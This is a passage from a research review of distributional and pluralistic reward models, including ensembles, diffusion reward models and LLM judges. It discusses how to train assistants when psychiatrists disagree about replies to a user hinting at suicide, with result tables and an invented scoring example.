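Zhang and colleagues had already set the scale of the scores using only human answers, by training on how strongly annotators preferred one reply over another. The model predicts a tie when an annotator's two scores differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference when they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference beyond that. These thresholds set the scale because stretching all the scores would change the predicted number of ties. The model also allows for annotators giving similar scores to similar replies.

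Suppose two replies have the same mean score. If the difference between an annotator's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will declare a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that 13% will declare a tie and 62% will have a significant preference, half of them for each reply. A Bradley-Terry model would predict an even split in both cases.

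For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the share of annotators who would give each rating from 1 to 5. A reply counts as divisive if the model predicts that both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

They used AUROC to measure how well the models distinguished strongly contested pairs from agreed ones. AUROC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair.

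| Model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of their own single-score models | 0.458 | 0.489 | 0.663 | 0.683 |
| Mean and variance, trained only on which reply won | 0.549 | 0.573 | 0.533 | 0.574 |
| Mean and variance, trained on strength of preference | 0.615 | 0.582 | 0.664 | 0.684 |
| Share of annotators giving each rating | – | 0.648 | – | 0.659 |

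The best distributional model's AUROC was 0.16 higher than the best single-score model's on each dataset. But the single-score models did slightly worse than guessing, so the gain over guessing was 0.12 on one dataset and 0.15 on the other. An AUROC of 0.648 is also modest. If the model's scores for agreed and contested pairs followed normal curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 20% of the agreed pairs would catch only about 38% of the contested ones.

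The model in the second row uses the training method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences. Its accuracy on MultiPref was barely above chance. Asking annotators how much they prefer a reply therefore seems to matter as much as choosing a distributional model.

Even a modest ability to detect disagreement can help a developer decide what to check by hand. WildBench is a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues ranked its prompts by how divisive their model predicted the replies would be, then read the top 50. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether an assistant should comply or refuse, and 8 were requests with several reasonable interpretations. They did not use their reward models to train an assistant.

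### Ensembles that vote like the annotators

An ensemble is a set of models used together. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train an ensemble of reward models that each give a reply one score. Each model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the total weight of the models that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. Halpern and colleagues measure how far an ensemble falls short of this by:

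calibration error = average over all pairs of (weight of models favouring A − share of annotators favouring A)²

If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, a single model that favours A has an error of (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. Two models weighted 0.6 and 0.4 have no error together if the first favours A and the second favours B. The difficulty is finding models that match the annotators on thousands of pairs at once.

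Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble is enough for a good match, and that its size doesn't need to grow with the number of annotators, for the same reason that an opinion poll doesn't need a larger sample for a larger population. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 copies, it would be at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points.

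Finding a perfect match is much harder. The researchers prove that it is NP-hard even for a single message when the exact vote shares are known. This means no efficient method works in all cases unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They therefore approximate a match by training the first model on the annotators' vote shares, training each later model on the remaining error, and readjusting the weights after each addition.

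In tests on four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower calibration error than any single model that picks a winner for each pair, and the gains levelled off at about six models. This comparison is a weak test of how well ensembles predict votes, because one Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60/40 split if it reports a probability. The advantage of an ensemble is that a developer could train a different assistant on each member, then let users choose between the assistants or show them several answers.

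Halpern and colleagues had each reward model rank 100 replies to each of 50 prompts, without training these assistants. The rankings differed considerably. That could mean the models had learned different standards, but poorly trained models would also rank replies differently.

### Why an ensemble can't recover hidden groups

Vote shares without annotator identities can't show which groups of annotators exist, so the members of an ensemble can't be assumed to represent groups such as safety-first and engagement-first clinicians. For example, if clinicians compare cautious, balanced and warm replies and split evenly on every pair, at least two very different populations would produce these votes.

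| | Half the clinicians rank the replies | The other half rank them |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | Cautious, balanced, warm | Warm, balanced, cautious |
| Population 2 | Balanced, cautious, warm | Warm, cautious, balanced |

In population 1, the balanced reply is everyone's second choice, and a developer might reasonably use it as a compromise. In population 2, it is the best reply for half the clinicians and the worst for the other half. Both populations produce the same pairwise votes, so collecting more of them would not help the developer distinguish the two. Recording which clinician cast each vote would, because the developer could see which choices were made by the same person.

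Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim for any ensemble that matches the votes. They argue that fixed groups describe people poorly anyway, because preferences change with context and members of the same group often disagree. This is a fair objection to grouping annotators by age or politics, but it is less convincing for clinical frameworks, which might be fairly stable across cases, though no one has tested this well.

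They also prove that a developer can remove extreme models from an ensemble without losing much calibration. They call a model extreme if it disagrees with annotators much more often than the best possible model does. Removing such models could remove a legitimate minority view. If 10% of clinicians insist on a disclaimer and the rest prefer replies without one, a model of the minority would disagree with a random clinician 90% of the time on pairs that differ only in the disclaimer, compared with 10% for a model of the majority.

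### Scores with several peaks

A normal distribution fitted to a divided panel's ratings can peak at a score that nobody gave, as some Beta curves do. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026), Wang, He and colleagues assume no particular shape for the distribution.

One reward model uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Training adds random noise to a reply's known rating, and a small network learns to predict that noise from the noisy rating and a language model's representation of the message and reply. To score a new reply, the network starts with pure noise and removes it in 10 steps, which leaves one plausible rating. Different starting noise can lead to a different rating, so 32 runs produce a rough distribution. Scoring a reply this way takes about 1.6 times as long as with an ordinary reward model.

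The main version was trained on 569,000 examples rated on up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. Some of these ratings came from AI models. A second version was trained on pairwise comparisons.

Wang and colleagues compared the predicted distributions with human disagreement, using HelpSteer2 replies that several people had rated from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the predicted distribution had several peaks for 37.6% of replies whose human ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The predictions therefore track disagreement only weakly, since they lacked several peaks for more than a third of the replies with both low and high ratings.

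The next table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, where lower is better. Of the three measures, only the Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart the ratings are.

| Quality and prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon | Sum of differences in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness, same distribution for every reply | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
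| Helpfulness, single score | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 |
| Correctness, diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness, same distribution for every reply | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| Correctness, single score | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

The diffusion model was closest to the human ratings of helpfulness on all three measures. For correctness, it did worse on two of them than a baseline that predicted the overall distribution of ratings for every reply without reading it. Wang and colleagues didn't include a model that predicts a separate normal distribution for each reply, so the test doesn't show whether letting the predicted distribution have several peaks helps.

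The distributions helped somewhat in choosing between replies. When the model skipped the 30% of decisions it was least certain about, its accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points on one benchmark. An ordinary reward model can also skip pairs with similar scores, but the researchers don't report how much that would help. When the model had to choose every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each reply's mean score as a penalty for uncertainty improved accuracy by 0.06 to 0.38 points.

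Wang and colleagues also trained an assistant with the diffusion model as the reward. It scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, while assistants trained with two ordinary reward models scored 73.6 and 71.5. On the harder Arena-Hard, the three assistants scored 2.0, 1.3 and 1.0, respectively. During training, the researchers averaged the 32 ratings and then the 19 qualities into one number, so the small improvement can't come from showing the assistant where people disagree. Learning a distribution may, however, have made the average more accurate.

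### What the designs need and what they gain

| Design | Needed from annotators | What the model learns | Effect on a trained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Several votes per pair and two quality labels per reply | A mean and a spread | Better scores from another reward model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several graded preferences per pair, or several ratings per reply | A mean and a spread, or the share giving each rating | Not tested |
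| Halpern and colleagues | Several votes per pair | A set of reward models that match the votes | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Ratings or comparisons | A distribution of any shape | Small gains, using only the average |

None of the designs requires data on who gave each label, which makes them easy to apply to existing datasets but also means they can't separate the sources of disagreement. A wide spread of labels might come from careless ratings, an ambiguous message or annotators using two different clinical frameworks.

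Rater offsets are a particular problem for models trained on ratings. A model trained on the three psychiatrists' pooled boundary scores would learn from Rater C that almost every reply has some chance of getting a 2. It would then predict disagreement even where all three psychiatrists would rank the replies in the same order.

### The missing tests on emotional support

All the real-data experiments described above used general requests to AI assistants or summaries of online posts. As of early December 2026, no published reward model appears to learn the spread of expert opinion about emotional support or mental health.

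Existing reward models for this field usually predict one score. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) uses a standard Bradley-Terry model. *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) trains reward models on participants' scores to rate the empathy of a conversation from 0 to 1. *PRMB*, a benchmark for testing reward models on counselling, treats the original counsellor's reply as the right choice, so predicting that another therapist might disagree does not improve a model's score.

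Other teams score the qualities of a reply separately but don't model differences between the people who judge it. Beikzadeh and colleagues train separate reward models for criteria such as empathy and safety. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) train a model to rate replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. During training they combine the ratings with fixed weights, including 0.25 for empathy and 0.20 for safety. With those weights, a reply rated 5 for empathy and 3 for safety scores higher than one rated 3 for empathy and 5 for safety, if their other ratings are equal. A psychiatrist who puts safety first would probably prefer the second reply. Keeping the seven ratings separate would at least let clinicians apply their own weights.

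*UPLME* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) predicts a spread for empathy scores, but it is not a reward model. The scores are people's reports of their own empathy, and the researchers treat the spread as noise in the labels.

The closest work with clinicians is a dataset called MENTAT, which Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) describe in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*. Eight psychiatric experts rated the possible answers to 57 questions about triage and clinical documentation from 0 to 100. The researchers chose questions with several plausible answers and deliberately kept those on which the experts disagreed. They then converted the ratings into comparisons and fitted a Bradley-Terry model with two extra numbers for each expert a:

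P(expert a prefers answer i to answer j) = 1 / (1 + e^−[γₐ + αₐ(βᵢ − βⱼ)])

Here β is an answer's quality, which is the same for all experts. The slope αₐ describes how sharply an expert distinguishes between answers. If answer i is better by 1 point and the offset is zero, an expert with a slope of 2 prefers it 88% of the time, and one with a slope of 0.5 prefers it 62%. Both experts favour the same answer, so the slope can't represent two clinical frameworks that rank the answers differently.

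The offset γₐ is meant to capture habits such as how an expert handles near-ties. But the published formula is flawed, because the probabilities of preferring i to j and j to i add up to 100% only if the offset is zero. If two answers are equally good and γₐ is 1, the formula gives the expert a 73% chance of preferring i to j and also a 73% chance of preferring j to i.

MENTAT provides answers for testing language models and doesn't cover supportive replies, but its design would be useful for studying them. The eight experts gave 657 sets of ratings for the 57 questions, an average of 11.5 per question, so some must have rated the same question more than once. Repeat ratings like these could show how much of the spread in ratings comes from experts changing their own minds.

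Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies, and these ratings could provide a first, small test. Researchers could check whether a distributional model trained on general requests predicts the widest spread for the replies that divided the psychiatrists most. They would first need to correct for some psychiatrists rating consistently higher than others, and three ratings per reply would be too few to check the shape of the predicted distributions.

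## Choosing what to train towards when experts differ

A distributional reward model might predict that a third of psychiatrists would object to a reply, but a developer still has to decide whether the assistant should write it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate three goals: covering the range of views, following one stated view faithfully, and matching how common each view is. The third goal suits a simulated opinion poll better than a crisis, because an assistant that matched the shares of expert opinion would answer the same suicidal user in one psychiatrist's way at some times and in another's at other times.

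### One message and three replies

Suppose a user writes, "I've been sorting out my things so nobody else has to. Anyway, how do I cancel a gym membership?" Jafari and colleagues describe three clinical frameworks that could favour different replies. A safety-first psychiatrist might want the assistant to ask directly about suicide and give a crisis line at once. An engagement-centred psychiatrist might want it to ask warmly what has been happening, then advise the user on getting help once they are talking. A culture-centred psychiatrist might want it to say that it is an AI and ask whom the user could safely speak to, since some people can't make a private call from home.

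The psychiatrists might score the three replies like this (the numbers are invented):

| Reply | Safety-first | Engagement-centred | Culture-centred | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line at once | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.00 | 2 |
| Warm question | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.67 | 2 |
| AI reminder and question about support | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 | 3 |

Ranking the replies by average score selects the warm question, while ranking them by their lowest score selects the AI reminder. If a 3 counts as acceptable, the reminder is also the only reply that all three psychiatrists accept, although two of them prefer the warm question.

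| Option | What it assumes | Who bears the cost if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | A point means the same to every psychiatrist, and one framework's gain can offset another's loss | Users whom the outvoted framework would have protected |
| Take the lowest score | The lowest scorer has noticed a danger that the others missed | Users who get a less helpful reply for no benefit |
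| Write a guideline and train raters to it | The writers chose a good standard | Users in situations the writers didn't foresee |
| Ask the user or use context | The user can answer, or the conversation reveals enough | Users who hide the risk or can't describe it |
| Accept several replies | Every accepted reply is safe enough | Users who get an accepted reply that suits them badly |
| Train several versions | The frameworks are stable, and someone can match users to them | Users who get the wrong version |

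### Averaging and taking the lowest score

Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging is a policy choice, because it determines which mistakes the assistant makes and who suffers from them. Escalating too readily may cut off a supportive conversation, which matters most to people with little access to professional care, while escalating too rarely puts people in acute crisis at risk.

The best evidence on how these rules affect a trained model comes from a study of lay raters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts, with about three raters per reply. They trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, using five methods of handling disagreement.

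| Ratings used for training | Change in the models' toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But averaging, which hides disagreement, worked about as well as keeping every rating. The poor result for unanimous replies may reflect a lack of data, since raters disagreed on 85% of the replies. The experiment also treats lower toxicity as better for everyone, so it can't show whether a minority's standard survived training.

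Using the lowest score as a precaution means obeying the strictest rater, which is different from protecting the worst-off user. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) links the choice between the best average and protection for the worst-off to an older dispute between utilitarians such as John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the culture-centred Rater C gave almost every reply a 2 for boundaries, so the lowest boundaries score would nearly always be 2 or less, and a reward model would learn little from it. The rule would also rarely follow Rater A, the psychiatrist who put safety first, because Rater A didn't have the lowest average on any of the eight factors.

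Xu and colleagues suggest measuring what a minority group loses compared with the model that would suit it best. This adjusts for annotators who score strictly. In the invented example, the culture-centred psychiatrist rates the warm question two points below their favourite reply, and the other two psychiatrists each rate the AI reminder two points below theirs, so the largest loss is the same for both replies. The lowest-score rule favoured the reminder only because the culture-centred psychiatrist gives scores a point lower overall.

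### Standardising or preserving disagreement

A developer can also choose one standard, write it down and train raters to apply it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive annotation, in contrast to descriptive annotation, which records annotators' own beliefs. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Only the detailed guidelines increased agreement. Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 in the group asked for a personal opinion, 0.15 in the group given a short definition and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines.

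Predictability is the other main argument for a written standard. Someone who mentions suicide on two different nights shouldn't be given a crisis line on only one of them. Clinicians and regulators can also test an assistant more easily against a written rule.

OpenAI takes this approach for ChatGPT. *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes the company's taxonomies as detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour in sensitive conversations. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* (The Decoder) reports that the share of compliant replies rose from 77% to 91% for suicide-related prompts and from 27% to 92% for psychosis-related ones. Training can therefore make an assistant follow a standard much more closely, but these figures don't measure whether the standard helps users.

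Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue for preserving disagreement because discarding relevant dissent can make a system less accurate and less fair. The dissenters may know something the majority doesn't. They cite models that disproportionately label African American English as toxic. A guideline could cause a similar loss in the suicide example. If it required a crisis line in every first reply, trained raters would agree and the data would look reliable, but the labels wouldn't show that some psychiatrists expect the rule to drive users away.

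Röttger and colleagues have a good reply to this objection, which is that a written guideline makes the chosen belief visible, so people can challenge it. A majority vote among raters with no guideline also settles the question, but it gives people no written rule to examine. This defence works only if the developer publishes the guideline and presents the contested parts as choices. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a guideline's writers may disregard minority beliefs if they exclude marginalised people from the process. They don't consider either kind of annotation superior.

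In an October 2025 position paper, Xu and colleagues go further than Fazelpour and Fleisher. They say researchers once treated differences between annotators as noise and later as a signal that could improve models. They want researchers to value this variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it reflects the plurality of human values. They recommend recruiting annotators as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, publishing each person's labels, and collecting ratings as well as comparisons.

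Someone who values disagreement only as information could accept all these recommendations. Fazelpour and Fleisher's condition that the disagreement must be relevant seems necessary, since there is little reason to preserve a misclick. Xu and colleagues also exclude errors, but may underestimate how common they are. They cite Zhang and colleagues as evidence that annotation errors explain fewer than a quarter of contested preferences, but that study had no way to detect misclicks.

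Xu and colleagues accept that some situations require a single decision, and they draw a comparison with courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions. An assistant could likewise follow one rule on suicide while its developer publishes the psychiatrists' objections. That would make replies predictable for users and give critics a specific rule to challenge.

### What developers disclose about annotators

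Outsiders can't tell whose standard an assistant follows unless its developer describes the annotators and their instructions. Xu and colleagues report that developers of major models virtually stopped describing annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. They rely on *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), which examined public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba.

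A few early reports described groups of 30 to 40 annotators, mostly under 35 and highly educated, and a 2022 OpenAI paper included the full instructions. Disclosure declined slightly less abruptly than Xu and colleagues suggest, because Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 described its screening tests, though not who the annotators were or how many took part. Chalkidis found no information about annotators in the documents on recent models. Companies may still screen and train annotators carefully, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

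OpenAI has since reported that more than 170 mental health experts helped improve ChatGPT's replies. That number doesn't show how many would put safety, engagement or cultural context first. Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers disclose which expert perspectives shaped a system and acknowledge the alternatives. They also suggest asking experts to state their clinical framework before rating.

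### Asking the user and using context

The message about the gym membership could mean that the user is planning suicide or moving abroad, and earlier messages could show which. OpenAI describes updates that help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges gradually over a conversation and respond more cautiously in the rare cases that need it. These updates address disagreement about what the message means, but the three psychiatrists may still want different replies even if the context makes the danger clear.

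Asking the user a question can resolve some of that remaining disagreement. For example, the answer to "Is there somewhere you could talk privately?" would give the culture-centred psychiatrist information they lack. Asking which style of support the user prefers is riskier, because a person who wants to avoid intervention could choose a style that never mentions it. Only a study that followed users could show whether asking helps.

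Jafari and colleagues note that the developer of a crisis-line tool knows roughly who will use it and can give more weight to suitable experts. The developer of a general assistant doesn't have this knowledge to rely on, and switching frameworks during a conversation remains an open problem. Jafari and colleagues also propose that strong disagreement between experts should trigger human review or more conservative behaviour. Human review leaves the disagreement unresolved, but conservative behaviour favours one side, and they warn that too much escalation can harm people with little access to care.

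### The Hidden Consensus study

People who prefer different replies may still find each other's choice acceptable. A developer who trains only on the winning reply would then penalise a good alternative. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in Malaysia, where several answers to the same question can be defensible. For example, an assistant could date independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

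The researchers took topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and used a language model to write prompts about contested issues. Three language models each wrote a reply to every prompt. The final dataset has 107 prompts and 20 participants, with three participants judging the replies to each prompt. Participants marked each reply as acceptable or not, gave a short reason, and could accept any number of the three.

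On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each acceptable to two or more participants. Participants accepted more than one reply in 70% of their 321 sets of judgements. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a reply with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Choosing a single winner by majority vote would keep only the first of these replies.

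Chua and colleagues also report that picking one winner distorts the overall results. The reply labelled A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, but they had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 respectively. Replies tied for first place on 44 prompts, so the tie-breaking rule could account for much of A's lead.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, each reply would have had a 72% chance of majority support, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two such replies. By the same calculation, 18% of prompts would have had at least two unanimously accepted replies, close to the 21.5% the researchers found. The study therefore shows that people often accept several replies, but gives little evidence that they agree on which ones.

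The study also didn't record which reply participants preferred, so it gives only indirect support to the idea that people who prefer different replies may accept both. A direct test would have each person choose a favourite and then mark every reply as acceptable or not.

Even so, the study identifies a weakness in pooled comparisons. A good reply that narrowly loses gets the same label as a dangerous one. Asking annotators whether each reply is acceptable would distinguish the two. A developer could then reward every widely accepted reply or show users more than one.

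Psychiatrists may agree on fewer acceptable replies than these participants did. If a 2 for boundaries means unacceptable, Rater C would have rejected nearly all the chatbot replies. But adding one sentence saying that the reply came from an AI might have made many of them acceptable to Rater C. A single reply to the message about the gym membership could include that reminder, a warm question and a crisis line. The psychiatrists might still disagree about the order and tone, but a developer should test a combined reply before concluding that their standards are incompatible.

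### Training several versions

If no single reply is acceptable to everyone, developers can train a separate reward model for each group, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes. Ali and colleagues found that such training can transfer differences between groups to models. For instance, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings.

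But people within each group also disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, so a version trained for either group would still hide many differences within it. Those who share a clinical framework might agree more, but researchers would need several psychiatrists from each framework to find out.

Developers would also have to test each version against the group it represents. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example in which two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other choose a particular answer. A model that swaps these percentages is badly wrong about both groups but still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

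Even if every version were accurate, someone would still have to choose between them. A therapist could choose one for a patient they know, but a person in crisis may not know which would help. Automatic selection would again depend on recognising the user's needs from the conversation.

### Language models as judges

A language model used as a judge can score far more replies than psychiatrists can, but it still needs a standard to score against. Kumar and colleagues used the median expert rating. If three experts gave a reply 2, 4 and 4, a judge trained to match that median would learn to give it a 4. The dissenting expert's view would be lost, just as it would if the developer used the median of the human ratings directly.

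Using several judges doesn't avoid this problem if they all aim to match the same combined label. Reese and colleagues found that a single model matched the human consensus slightly better than a group of models did, and they plan to use domain experts as raters in future work. Badawi and colleagues also average each chatbot's scores over many conversations before comparing judges with clinicians. A judge could therefore rank the chatbots correctly and still misjudge many of the individual replies that a reward model has to score.

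Agreement among judges can also come from the rubric. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the average correlation between model judges rose from about 0.24 to 0.62 as the researchers standardised the rubric. They conclude that most reported agreement between judges isn't genuine convergence in judgement. That seems too strong, since people also need a shared question before they can meaningfully agree on an answer. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from its finding that a rubric reduced the average disagreement between models rating political positions from 2.43 to 2.12 points. This result can't show whether the models moved closer to the truth or just to the rubric. The paper recommends also running judges without definitions to measure how much the rubric changes their scores.

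A developer could give a judge all three psychiatrists' views and ask for one overall score. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), a study of group recommendations, distinguishes applying a rule correctly from having the authority to choose it. If the developer didn't specify a rule for combining the views, the judge's score would still give some views more weight than others, and nobody would have approved that weighting.

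Using a separate judge for each of the three frameworks would show where they conflict. The judges could flag new replies that satisfy one framework and fail another, and psychiatrists could concentrate on those.
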